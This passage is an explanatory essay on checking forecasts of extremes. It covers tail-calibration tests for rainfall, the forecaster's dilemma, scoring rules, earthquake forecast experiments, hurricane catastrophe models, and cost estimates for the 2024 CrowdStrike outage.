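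Allen and colleagues call the reverse case the "misinformed forecaster". In a simplified version, half of all days are calm and half are stormy, and rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm on calm days and 10 mm on stormy ones. The forecaster knows all this but can't tell which kind of day is coming, and tosses a coin to decide which of the two distributions to forecast.

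Rain above 20 mm falls on 13.5% of stormy days and almost never on calm ones, so it falls on 6.8% of days overall. The forecaster also gives it an average chance of 6.8%, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But nearly all the days above 20 mm are stormy, and the forecaster has called half of them calm. On those days, the forecaster predicts an average excess of 2 mm, but the true average is 10 mm. About 30% of all excesses therefore fall in the top 5% of their forecast distributions. In the original example, days vary continuously instead of being of two kinds, and as the threshold rises, almost every excess falls at the very top of its forecast distribution.

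The misinformed forecaster can pass the occurrence test only because the forecast changes from day to day, which lets errors on individual days average out. Many loss forecasts don't change in this way. For example, an insurer might use one distribution of yearly losses for every company and year. Allen and colleagues prove that for a single fixed distribution, correct occurrence at all extreme thresholds is enough for tail calibration. The chance that a loss above $10 million also exceeds $50 million is the probability of exceeding $50 million divided by the probability of exceeding $10 million, so if both probabilities are right, the severity is right as well.

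This doesn't make severity easier to validate in practice. A correct occurrence ratio at $10 million doesn't validate a forecast of losses above $50 million, and there are fewer losses to count at higher thresholds.

### Results from 112 weather stations

Allen and colleagues used daily forecasts, issued one day ahead, for 112 stations across central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They had 81,548 forecasts, each paired with a measurement. They set thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, which are roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of the measurements. About 2,400 measurements were therefore above the lowest threshold and about 400 above the highest.

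They compared four forecasts, all based on the weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF):

- the raw ensemble, which is a set of 51 runs of the model;
- a smoothed version, which replaces the 51 values with a continuous logistic distribution;
- a logistic distribution with statistical corrections for the model's usual errors;
- a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution with corrections of the same kind. Statisticians developed this family of distributions for maxima, and it allows for heavier tails.

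They estimated the corrections from twenty years of earlier forecasts, so the 2017 and 2018 measurements were a proper validation.

The raw ensemble did badly, especially at higher thresholds. Its 51 runs were too close together, and when none of them produces more than 15 mm, the forecast chance of exceeding that amount is zero. Smoothing improved the tail but seemed to make overall calibration worse. The corrected logistic forecast was much better calibrated overall, but its tail was far too light. For all three forecasts, both tests gave p-values of practically zero at 10 and 15 mm, so results this far from calibration would almost never occur if the forecasts were right.

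The corrected GEV forecast did much better, and Allen and colleagues describe it as tail calibrated. Its p-values are less clear than that.

| Threshold | Occurrence test | Severity test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At the usual 5% level, the GEV forecast fails one of the two tests at every threshold, but this may make it look worse than it is. The tests assume that all the measurements are independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the true p-values are probably higher. With thousands of measurements, a test can also reject a forecast for an error too small to matter. The GEV forecast was clearly far better than the others in the tail, but it may not have been fully calibrated.

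Allen and colleagues say in the main text that they reach similar conclusions if each station has its own threshold, based on local rainfall. This is inconsistent with an appendix, where they write that none of the methods had evenly spread excesses under those thresholds. They count three methods there instead of four, so they may have written the appendix before adding the GEV forecast.

The logistic forecasts were only about 1% more accurate than the GEV forecasts on the standard overall score. Someone who chose between them on that score would have picked the logistic forecasts, which were the unreliable ones for extreme rain.

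### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only by which was closest on the days with extreme outcomes is misleading. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know in advance and a larger part that nobody can. The outcomes average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster predicts the knowable part. The "extremist" has the same information but always adds 2.5. The "unconditional" forecaster has no information and always predicts 0.

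| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

On all outcomes, the extremist is much the worst. On the largest 5%, the extremist wins.

Most of the largest outcomes are large because the unpredictable part happened to be large. When the outcome is 2, the visible part averages 0.67, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33 on average and the extremist's is too high by 1.17. The perfect forecaster has made no mistake, because nobody could have known which days would have such large outcomes.

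Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. If people look at forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. Their paper cites the trial of Italian scientists after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

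The remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains this with supermarket sales. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had expected sales above zero, so all of those forecasts were too high, even if the forecaster was perfectly calibrated. If the evaluator instead takes all the products with expected sales of five, their actual sales should average about five when the forecaster is calibrated.

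The severity test also looks only at outcomes above a threshold, but it avoids the same mistake by adjusting the forecast too. It compares the outcome with the conditional excess distribution, which already assumes that the outcome passed the threshold, so it doesn't penalize a forecaster for having thought this unlikely. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster would pass the severity test on the largest 5% of outcomes, while the extremist would fail because the forecast excesses are too large. The extremist would also fail the occurrence test badly, with an occurrence ratio of about 0.06, because it gave these outcomes an average chance of about 81%.

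### Record heat in 2022

The same dilemma may have misled researchers in several studies that found AI weather models worse than traditional physics-based models at forecasting record-breaking heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that those studies compared different kinds of forecast. The AI models they tested learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is nearly always milder than a record. A single run of a physics model is one possible outcome, so it can overshoot the actual temperature.

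When a record occurred, ECMWF's single high-resolution run predicted a higher value than the average of its ensemble more than 80% of the time. So the single run looks better than the ensemble average on records, even though both come from the same forecasting system.

They then used the occurrence and severity tests to compare full probability distributions for heat over land in 2022. A "record" is a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. The occurrence ratios are for forecasts three days ahead, and the missed records cover a range of lead times.

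| Forecast | Occurrence ratio for records | Records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |

Both AI models passed the occurrence test, and they also passed the severity test because their excesses were very close to evenly spread. The raw ensemble predicted too few records, while the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 for each one that occurred.

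The last column counts only days when a record happened, so it again favors models that forecast records too often (the extremist's advantage). The occurrence ratio shows that the corrected ensemble does this, which is probably part of why it looks as good as the AI models in that column.

The study covers a single year, and one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places at once. The large gap between the AI models and the raw ensemble would probably remain in a longer test, but the difference between 0.97 and 0.95 might not.

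### Proper and weighted scoring rules

The occurrence and severity tests show whether a forecast is reliable, but they don't rank forecasts. Forecasters rank them with a *scoring rule*, which gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they believe.

The Brier score is a proper rule for yes-or-no events. The penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, where $p$ is the forecast probability. If the true probability is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% has an expected penalty of 0.0196, and one who says 20% has an expected penalty of 0.052. But if the evaluator selects cases by their outcome, counting only the years in which the event happens, the penalty is always $(1-p)^2$. The rule is then no longer proper, because the best forecast is 100% whatever the forecaster believes.

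For amounts such as rainfall, there are two common proper rules. The logarithmic score is $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the forecast's probability density. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold $z$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\} \right)^2 dz$$

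The term $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$, and 0 otherwise.

*Weighted scoring rules* emphasize extremes without discarding any cases. The threshold-weighted CRPS, for example, takes the same integral only over $z$ above $t$. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of more than 15 mm on a day that stays dry still receives a penalty, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

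The censored likelihood score is a weighted version of the logarithmic score, and it divides neatly into occurrence and severity. If the outcome is at or below $t$, the penalty is $-\log F(t)$. If it is above $t$, the penalty is

$$-\log\left(1 - F(t)\right) - \log f_t(y - t)$$

where $f_t$ is the density of the conditional excess distribution. The first term depends only on the forecast chance of exceeding $t$, and the second only on the forecast of size. The forecaster who was ten times too low would pay an extra $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, in the first term for every loss above the threshold, and nothing extra in the second.

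### Brehmer and Strokorb's result

However, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that under any proper scoring rule, weighted or not, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected penalty as close as you like to that of the true distribution.

The proof is short. Let $G$ be the true distribution and $H$ one with a heavier tail. Mix them to make a forecast $F$ that gives a small weight $\lambda$ to $H$ and the rest to $G$. Write $\bar{S}(F, G)$ for the expected penalty of forecasting $F$ when $G$ is true. Then

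$$\bar{S}(F, G) - \bar{S}(G, G) \le \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lambda} \left[ \bar{S}(G, H) - \bar{S}(H, H) \right]$$

This follows from applying properness twice. If $F$ were true, the expected penalty for forecasting $F$ would be no larger than for forecasting $G$, and if $H$ were true, the expected penalty for forecasting $H$ would be no larger than for forecasting $F$. The bracket doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so if it is finite, the difference in penalties can be made as small as you like by choosing a small enough $\lambda$. But however small $\lambda$ is, $F$ still has the tail of $H$ far enough out.

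For example, suppose the true distribution of losses is exponential with a mean of $10 million. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is then about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. If a forecast moves one thousandth of its weight from this distribution to one with a 1% chance of exceeding $1 billion, the forecast chance of such a loss rises to one in 100,000, and the expected penalty rises by at most about a thousandth of the bracket.

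Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the true distribution has a lower expected penalty than a forecast with the wrong tail, but the difference may be too small to detect. Allen and colleagues go a little too far when they summarise the result by saying that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the two. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says more carefully that small differences in expected scores need not imply similar tails.

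Using many scoring rules at once doesn't solve the problem either. Allen and colleagues prove that if a collection of rules always kept a minimum gap in score between the truth and forecasts with heavier tails, it would put no upper limit on the penalty for a forecast whose tail is lighter than the true one. The collection would therefore be of little use for ranking imperfect forecasts, which is the main purpose of scoring rules.

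The two tests of tail calibration examine the tail directly, so thousands of ordinary days don't obscure an error there. But the tests still need outcomes above the threshold, or enough trials to make the absence of such outcomes surprising. In the example above, the mixed forecast implies one loss above $1 billion in every 100,000 trials. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 trials without such a loss to reject that forecast.

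### Training forecasts to be reliable in the tail

Forecasters often fit their models by minimising the CRPS, which does little to check the tail of the forecast. In a study of UK wind speeds, Wessel and colleagues trained the same neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of the training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably well calibrated for strong winds and others were badly miscalibrated.

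They then tried to improve the tail by adding one of two terms to the quantity that the model minimises. The first was the threshold-weighted CRPS, and the second was a direct penalty for tail miscalibration, covering both occurrence and severity. They used three kinds of model: a simple statistical one, the neural network, and a generative model that produces samples of possible wind speeds. They trained the models on data from 124 weather stations up to the end of 2020 and tested them on the following fifteen months. The table shows the change compared with training on the CRPS alone, and positive numbers are improvements.

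| Model | Added to the training | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Simple statistical | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| Generative | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

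The fall of 187% looks worse than it is because the simple model was already well calibrated overall, so a small absolute change is a large percentage. The weighted CRPS seems the better choice here, since it improved performance in the tail by nearly half in all three models and did little harm elsewhere. Brehmer and Strokorb's result doesn't rule this out, because it allows a scoring rule to miss some errors in the tail but doesn't imply that it misses all of them.

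Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising models only for poor results on the severity test. This made the excesses more evenly spread, but it did so by moving a large amount of probability above the threshold, so the models forecast strong winds far too often. The severity test can't detect this error, for the same reason it couldn't detect the forecaster who was ten times too low.

The threshold for "strong" wind in this study was 12.5 metres per second, or 45 km/h, which is well below the speed at which wind damages buildings. Wessel and colleagues wanted to test higher thresholds but didn't have enough data.

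## Earthquakes and hurricanes: separate checks in practice

Rainfall forecasters collected thousands of wet days in two years, but destructive winds and large earthquakes are too rare for that. Seismologists and insurance modellers still check frequency and size separately. Seismologists publish a forecast of both, wait several years and test each part against the earthquakes that followed. Hurricane modellers can test a loss estimate after a single storm, but they depend on about a century of records for the frequency of storms.

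### How seismologists set up the test

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group that tests earthquake forecasts, took over an experiment in California. *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* (Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) describes the experiment's rules. Research groups submitted nearly all their forecasts before January 2006 and could not change them afterwards. Each forecast divides the state and its surroundings into cells of 0.1 degrees of latitude by 0.1 degrees of longitude, and magnitudes from 4.95 upwards into steps of 0.1. It gives the expected number of earthquakes in five years for every cell and magnitude step.

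A very large earthquake can trigger hundreds of others, which would dominate the count. Some forecasts therefore cover only mainshocks, and the testers remove aftershocks from the record with an algorithm that everyone agreed on in advance. No physical measurement distinguishes a mainshock from an aftershock, so the count depends partly on the choice of algorithm.

The *number test* adds up the whole table and compares the total with the number of earthquakes that occurred. It assumes that the count follows a Poisson distribution around the forecast total. A forecast fails if the observed count is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of that distribution.

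The *magnitude test* first removes the count. Let $\lambda_m$ be the forecast number of earthquakes in magnitude step $m$, added up over all cells, and let $N$ be the number that occurred. The testers rescale the forecast to

$$\lambda'_m = \lambda_m \times \frac{N}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

so that its total equals $N$. They calculate how probable the observed magnitudes are under the rescaled forecast, and then do the same for many sets of earthquakes simulated from the forecast itself. The forecast fails if the observed result is at either extreme of the simulated ones. The two tests therefore do the same jobs as the occurrence and severity ratios for rainfall, and multiplying every number in the table by ten would change only the result of the number test.

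### A model that failed on number and passed on magnitude

In *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017) applied these tests to several periods. The model that performed best in the original experiment, by Helmstetter and two co-authors, uses the locations of small earthquakes since the early 1980s to forecast larger ones. It forecast 10.6 mainshocks for every two and a half years, so the table below scales that figure up for longer periods.

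| Period | Mainshocks forecast | Mainshocks observed | Number test | Magnitude test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 21 | 17 | pass | pass |
| 2011–2015 | 21 | 12 | fail | pass |
| 2006–2015 | 42 | 29 | fail | pass |
| 1967–2006 | 169 | 179 | pass | pass |

If the forecast of 21 mainshocks in 2011–2015 was right, the chance of 12 or fewer was about 2.3%, just under the limit of 2.5%. With one more mainshock, the chance would have been 4.1% and the model would have passed.

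The model's long-run rate was probably right. Between 1932 and 2004, the region averaged 10.59 mainshocks every two and a half years, almost exactly the forecast rate. The years 2011–2015 were unusually quiet. Strader and colleagues tested twelve models from the original experiment, and eleven forecast too many earthquakes. Those eleven failures are not independent evidence, because all of them result from the same low earthquake count.

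By contrast, two models from the US Geological Survey passed the number test in both five-year periods but forecast too few earthquakes for 1967–2006. Strader and colleagues conclude that five years is too short to judge a forecast's long-term reliability. They treat the forty-year test only as a sanity check, because the modellers had used data from those years.

One model seems to have forecast the number of earthquakes well but not their magnitudes. It simulates friction on a fixed network of faults and covers only southern California. Over the ten years to 2015 it forecast about 15 mainshocks there, and 12 occurred, a difference well within chance. But it failed the magnitude test over the full ten years, after passing it in each five-year period, when there were only nine and then three earthquakes to test it against.

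### What a pass on magnitude is worth

Every forecast except that model's passed the magnitude test in every period. Strader and colleagues attribute this to the similar size distributions that most of the models use. These distributions follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes typically become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

Twelve earthquakes are also too few to reveal a moderate error in the distribution of magnitudes. Under this law, magnitudes above a threshold follow an exponential distribution, and twelve observations determine its rate only to within about 29% (one standard error, or $1/\sqrt{12}$). Suppose earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude in a model, but the true factor is 6.3. The true exponential rate is then 20% lower than the model's, a difference that a test on twelve earthquakes would rarely detect.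 But 2.5% of the earthquakes above the threshold exceed it by at least two units, compared with 1% in the model. For a city near a fault, that error matters more than whether the region has 12 or 21 moderate earthquakes. Only four mainshocks of magnitude 6 or more occurred in the ten years, so Strader and colleagues could not assess the forecasts of large earthquakes.

Lowering the magnitude threshold by one unit gives about ten times as many earthquakes. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, a 2026 preprint by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, reports on 27 models that CSEP ran automatically between August 2007 and August 2018. The models issued more than 50,000 next-day forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above, and 597 such earthquakes occurred. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the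 observed number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes.

This is much better evidence on size, because 597 earthquakes determine the exponential rate to within about 4%. Forecasting the number of earthquakes was harder. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (2023) reported early results from the same experiment, in which most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods. However, if the Gutenberg–Richter law holds, the expected number at magnitude 6.95 or above is only about 0.6 of the 597, so forecasts of the most destructive earthquakes still depend on the law holding at magnitudes where there is little data to check it.

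Errors in measuring size also weaken both tests, because they change the count. If a network reads every magnitude 0.1 too high, about 26% more earthquakes pass the threshold. *Magnitude Uncertainties Impact Seismic Rate Estimates, Forecasts and Predictability Experiments* (2007) found in simulations that a forecast from the true model can fail the tests in a realistic one-year trial because the forecast was made from noisy data. Insurers have the same problem if they count losses above $10 million and some are later revised.

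Differences in magnitude scales also make forecasts harder to check. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023), in *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?*, tested a global model called GEAR1 in Italy, where the official record used a different magnitude scale from the model. They had to divide GEAR1's forecast rates by 1.602 to make them comparable with the record.

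They also show how much one cluster of earthquakes can affect a result. The 2012 Emilia sequence included 11 earthquakes above the Italian threshold, as many as the whole country had in 2014–2021. Some models that did well in a test that included Emilia did not do well in the later one. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, are more optimistic because the ranking of models was stable over their ten-year test. But a ranking only compares forecasts with each other, so the best one may still have the wrong rate.

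### The parts of a hurricane model

Seismologists test forecasts of magnitude, but insurers need to know the cost. They use a *catastrophe model*, which simulates many possible events and calculates what each would cost. Cotality's *Catastrophe modeling 101* (2026), a guide by a company that sells such models, divides them into four parts:

- The hazard part simulates storms, including their tracks, their intensity and how often each is expected.
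- The exposure part records where the insured buildings are, what they are worth and how people built them.
- The vulnerability part estimates how much of a building's value a given wind speed destroys.
- The financial part applies deductibles and policy limits to work out what the insurer pays.

Suppose a house worth $400,000 experiences gusts of 120 miles per hour, and the vulnerability part gives damage of 15% at that speed. The damage is $60,000, and with a deductible of $8,000 the insurer pays $52,000. The model repeats this for every building and every simulated storm. In symbols, the insured loss from storm $e$ is

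$$L(e) = \sum_b \text{pay}_b\left(V_b \times d_b(w_b(e))\right)$$

where $V_b$ is the value of building $b$, $w_b(e)$ the wind there, $d_b$ the share of the value destroyed at that wind speed, and $\text{pay}_b$ the policy's terms. If storm $e$ has a yearly rate of $\lambda_e$, losses greater than $x$ occur at a yearly rate of

$$r(x) = \sum_{e:\, L(e) > x} \lambda_e$$

The assumptions about frequency are all in the rates $\lambda_e$, and those about severity are all in the losses $L(e)$. Some models of software failure have a similar structure, with outages in place of storms.

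To check severity, a modeller uses a past storm instead of a simulated one. The modeller enters the storm's measured track and winds, runs the model on the policies in force at the time, and compares the modelled loss with the claims insurers paid. This comparison doesn't use the rates $\lambda_e$, so one storm can test the severity side of the model without testing the frequency side.

### Hurricane Andrew

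Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, Florida, on 24 August 1992 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. Catastrophe models existed, but few insurers trusted them. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling company Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987, later told Business Insurance that before Andrew people thought the worst case was about $7 billion.

| Estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
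| The industry's worst case before Andrew | about $7 billion |
| The industry's early projections after landfall | mid-single-digit billions |
| AIR's estimate within hours of landfall | could exceed $13 billion |
| Final loss | about $15.5 billion |
| Same storm and track today, Karen Clark & Company | $70 billion |
| Same storm and track today, RMS and Verisk | about $100 billion |

All the figures except the first come from Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). At least 11 insurers became insolvent, and by one count 16 or more failed in 1992 and 1993.

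AIR made its estimate before insurers had paid the claims, so the comparison is a real validation, and AIR did far better than the rest of the industry. But "could exceed $13 billion" is an imprecise forecast that would also have fit a loss of $25 billion. AIR Worldwide's *25 Years Later* attributes $0.5 billion of the final loss to Andrew's second landfall, in Louisiana two days later, so the fairest figure to compare with an estimate for Florida is $15.0 billion.

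People also remember this estimate partly because it was good, so a record of every estimate would be more convincing. AIR Worldwide (2012) charted its real-time estimates against actual losses for hurricanes from 1992 to 2011. For most storms the chart shows the low and high ends of AIR's range, but for Dennis, Katrina, Rita and Wilma it shows only a single, final estimate. If AIR revised these four estimates as more information came in, they are a weaker test than the Andrew estimate, including for Katrina, one of the most important storms to get right.

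The modern estimates show how far modellers disagree about severity. The storm and its track are fixed, so nobody has to estimate its frequency, yet the RMS and Verisk estimates are more than 40% above Karen Clark & Company's. The old claims cannot be used to tell which estimate is right, because Florida's population has grown by 72% since 1992 and construction now costs more.

Small changes in a storm's track matter even more. According to Insurance Journal, Andrew would have caused over $200 billion in insured losses if it had hit Miami directly. Cotality says losses from a 2025 hailstorm near Dallas would have tripled if the storm had moved 20 miles north. That figure is also a model's output, and there are no insurance claims to compare it with.

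### A century of storms

Andrew's cost does not show how often such storms occur. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992), three months after the storm, Clark wrote that Andrew was "not the 'Big One'" and that insurers were wrong to treat it as a rare event. She may have been right, but the accuracy of AIR's loss estimate was not evidence for her claim about frequency.

Andrew is one of only four hurricanes known to have hit the continental United States at Category 5 strength since 1900, or about one every 31 years. If such storms arrive independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from one every 12 years to one every 115 years. By the method used earlier to compare 1% and 2% forecasts, if the true rate is one every 31 years, it would take about 480 years of records on average for the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1 over a rate half as high. Any particular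 stretch of coast has even fewer such storms on record.

Cotality's models contain hundreds of thousands of simulated events, but simulation doesn't add to the historical evidence. A run of 100,000 simulated years has about 500 years with a loss above the 1-in-200 level, so the modeller can calculate the 1-in-200 loss very precisely. But the rates and intensities in the simulation still come largely from about 125 real years.

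Modellers reasonably reply that they don't rely only on the four worst storms. Ordinary hurricanes provide data on where storms form, how they move and how intense they become, and a simulation can combine these into storms that nobody has seen. Cotality's chief actuary, Howard Kunst, says that nothing in the historical record came close to predicting a Category 5 hurricane hitting Miami. Seismologists make a similar argument when they use small earthquakes to forecast large ones. This reasoning works if the same patterns hold at the extremes, where there is the least data to check whether they do.

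The past rate may also be out of date. Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* describes models that represent the climate of the next ten years, not the average of the past century. This is sensible if the climate is changing, but it makes the frequency harder to validate, because the forecast is meant to differ from most of the record.

### Florida's standards

Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to review hurricane models. An insurer that submits home insurance rates to the state must use methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not adjust them. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) has separate standards for frequency and loss, and requires modellers to submit forms with their results.

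| What the commission reviews | Standards and forms |
|---|---|
| Frequency | The base set of hurricanes; probability distributions; annual occurrence rates; the probability and frequency of hurricanes making landfall in Florida each year |
| Damage | Separate damage functions for buildings, for contents and for costs that depend on time, such as living elsewhere during repairs |
| Loss from known storms | Replication of known hurricane losses; comparisons with claims data from Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer |
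| Frequency and loss together | Average yearly losses; exceedance estimates; probable maximum losses |

This arrangement is better than reviewing only the final loss curve. A model with too many storms and too little damage per storm could produce a plausible average yearly loss, but it would probably not match either the occurrence rates or the known losses. The commission's standard on the independence of a model's components is also relevant to this problem.

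The review has weaknesses. Replicating a known loss is easier than forecasting an unknown one, and outsiders can't examine the comparison with Citizens' claims because the commission treats it as a trade secret. Five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant in November 2025, including those for experts in meteorology and statistics, but its professional team, which visits the modellers and inspects their work, included several people from both fields.

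### Errors that cancel, and models tuned to old storms

A model can match the total claims from a storm even when its wind speeds and the damage it predicts at each speed are both wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that damage rises with the fifth power of wind speed and that a model's winds for one storm are 10% too high. That error alone would make the modelled damage 61% too high. If the model also predicts 38% too little damage at every wind speed, the two errors cancel and the modelled loss is correct. If its winds for the next storm are accurate, the modelled loss will be 38% too low.

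Measuring the wind directly would expose this, but instruments often fail where the wind is strongest. One of the highest gusts in Hurricane Andrew, estimated at 177 miles per hour, comes from a private house where the structure failed and ended the observation.

Modellers mainly address this by comparing more than the total loss. For homes, AIR's presentation compares modelled and observed losses separately for buildings, contents and living expenses, and for businesses it includes lost income. Errors are less likely to cancel in all of these at once. If the modelled winds are wrong for a whole neighbourhood, though, every comparison there has the same error. Hurricane Andrew destroyed more than 63,500 houses and damaged over 101,000 others, but because houses can share errors in this way, they don't provide 160,000 independent tests of a model.

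Modellers also use past claims to build their damage functions. If they then check the model against the same claims, a good fit shows mainly that they adjusted it well. AIR's charts show two successive versions of its model beside the observed losses. If AIR had used those losses to revise the model, a closer fit in the newer version would not validate it. WTW sets a higher standard by asking modellers to show that no other plausible model could have fitted the past data equally well. A model whose errors in wind and damage offset each other would not meet this standard, because a model without those errors would fit the total losses just as well.

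Modellers can test a model without giving up data by recording an estimate before the outcome is known, as AIR did in 1992 and CSEP does routinely. They should also publish all their estimates, including those that turned out badly. The alternative is to leave a storm out when building the model and use it only for testing, but severe storms are few, and leaving out Andrew would discard some of the best data on extreme winds.

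Insurers may need years to settle the claims from a large storm, because owners find more damage, reopen claims or sue. Repair costs also rise when thousands of people need builders at once, which insurers call demand surge. A model's loss estimate can look too high against the claims paid in the first year but too low against the final total, so a comparison needs to give the date of both figures.

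A modeller may also blame a poor result on the insurer's data. Insurance Journal's article, by someone who started at RMS in 1998, describes insurers' records that contain outdated values and put buildings in the wrong construction class. Blaming the data is often fair, but it can excuse almost any poor result. Correcting the records and rerunning the model, with nothing else changed, tests whether the data were at fault.

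### After a 1-in-200-year loss

Insurers usually express an exceedance probability as a *return period*, which is one divided by the yearly probability. The 100-year loss has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year and a 26% chance of being exceeded at least once in thirty years. The name can mislead people into expecting a gap of a hundred years between such losses.

The 100-year loss also differs from the loss in a 100-year storm, though Clark says insurers commonly confuse the two. The 100-year loss takes account of every storm that could affect an insurer, including many that miss most of the buildings it insures. A 100-year storm is defined by how rare its wind intensity is for the region. If such a storm hits the city where the insurer has most of its policies, the loss can be far greater than the 100-year loss.

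When a model puts a loss at 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years, and it happens the next year, the insurer can run the actual storm through the model to help tell bad luck from a bad model. Suppose the loss was $2 billion, but the model produces only $800 million from the measured winds, a loss it puts at once every 40 years. Then the storm wasn't especially rare by the model's own estimate. The model underestimated the cost by a factor of 2.5, and the insurer should look for the error in the damage functions or the building records.

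If the model instead produces about $2 billion, its severity estimate is good, but its estimate of how often such storms occur may still be too low. The loss was four times as probable under a yearly chance of 2% as under one of 0.5%, so someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now give 2% a probability of 80%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct figure would then take about another 125 years on average if 2% is right, and about 535 if 0.5% is right.

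An insurer can't wait that long, but it can use data from other places. Combining records from many coasts gives it a larger number of severe storms to study, which helps if the coasts are similar enough. Seismologists have had some success with this approach. Bayona and colleagues compared GEAR1, a global model built using data on earthquakes around the world, with 19 models built for particular regions. GEAR1 ranked first in New Zealand, second in California and third in Italy, although these rankings depend on how well a model forecasts where earthquakes happen as well as how many.

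## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024: forecasting the size of a shared software failure

In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, systems at many companies failed at once because they depended on one supplier. Insurers fear the same kind of failure from shared AI models, although AI did not cause this outage. Analysts estimated its cost within days. Because the outage had already happened, they estimated only the size of the loss, not its probability, as AIR did in the hours after Hurricane Andrew came ashore.

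CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. The update supplied 21 data fields where the receiving software expected 20, according to Actuarial Review. CrowdStrike had a fix within about an hour, but many machines took days to restore. About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, according to *Insured losses From CrowdStrike outages could hit $1.08 Billion among Fortune 500* in Insurance Business. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights, according to *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter.

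### The economic loss

The best-known estimate of the losses is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release from a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure. It covers direct losses to the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. About one in four of these companies were disrupted, and they lost $43.6 million on average, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Average losses by industry ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that healthcare companies lost the most in total, $1.94 billion.

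Guidewire Cyence, which models cyber losses, estimated only $1 billion to $3 billion. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, had to choose between this estimate and Parametrix's $5.4 billion for a dataset of cyber catastrophes, and settled on $1.7 billion. His main reason was that Parametrix's figure conflicted with insurers' estimates of the insured loss. This reason seems weak, because Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, which is close to other estimates of the insured loss.

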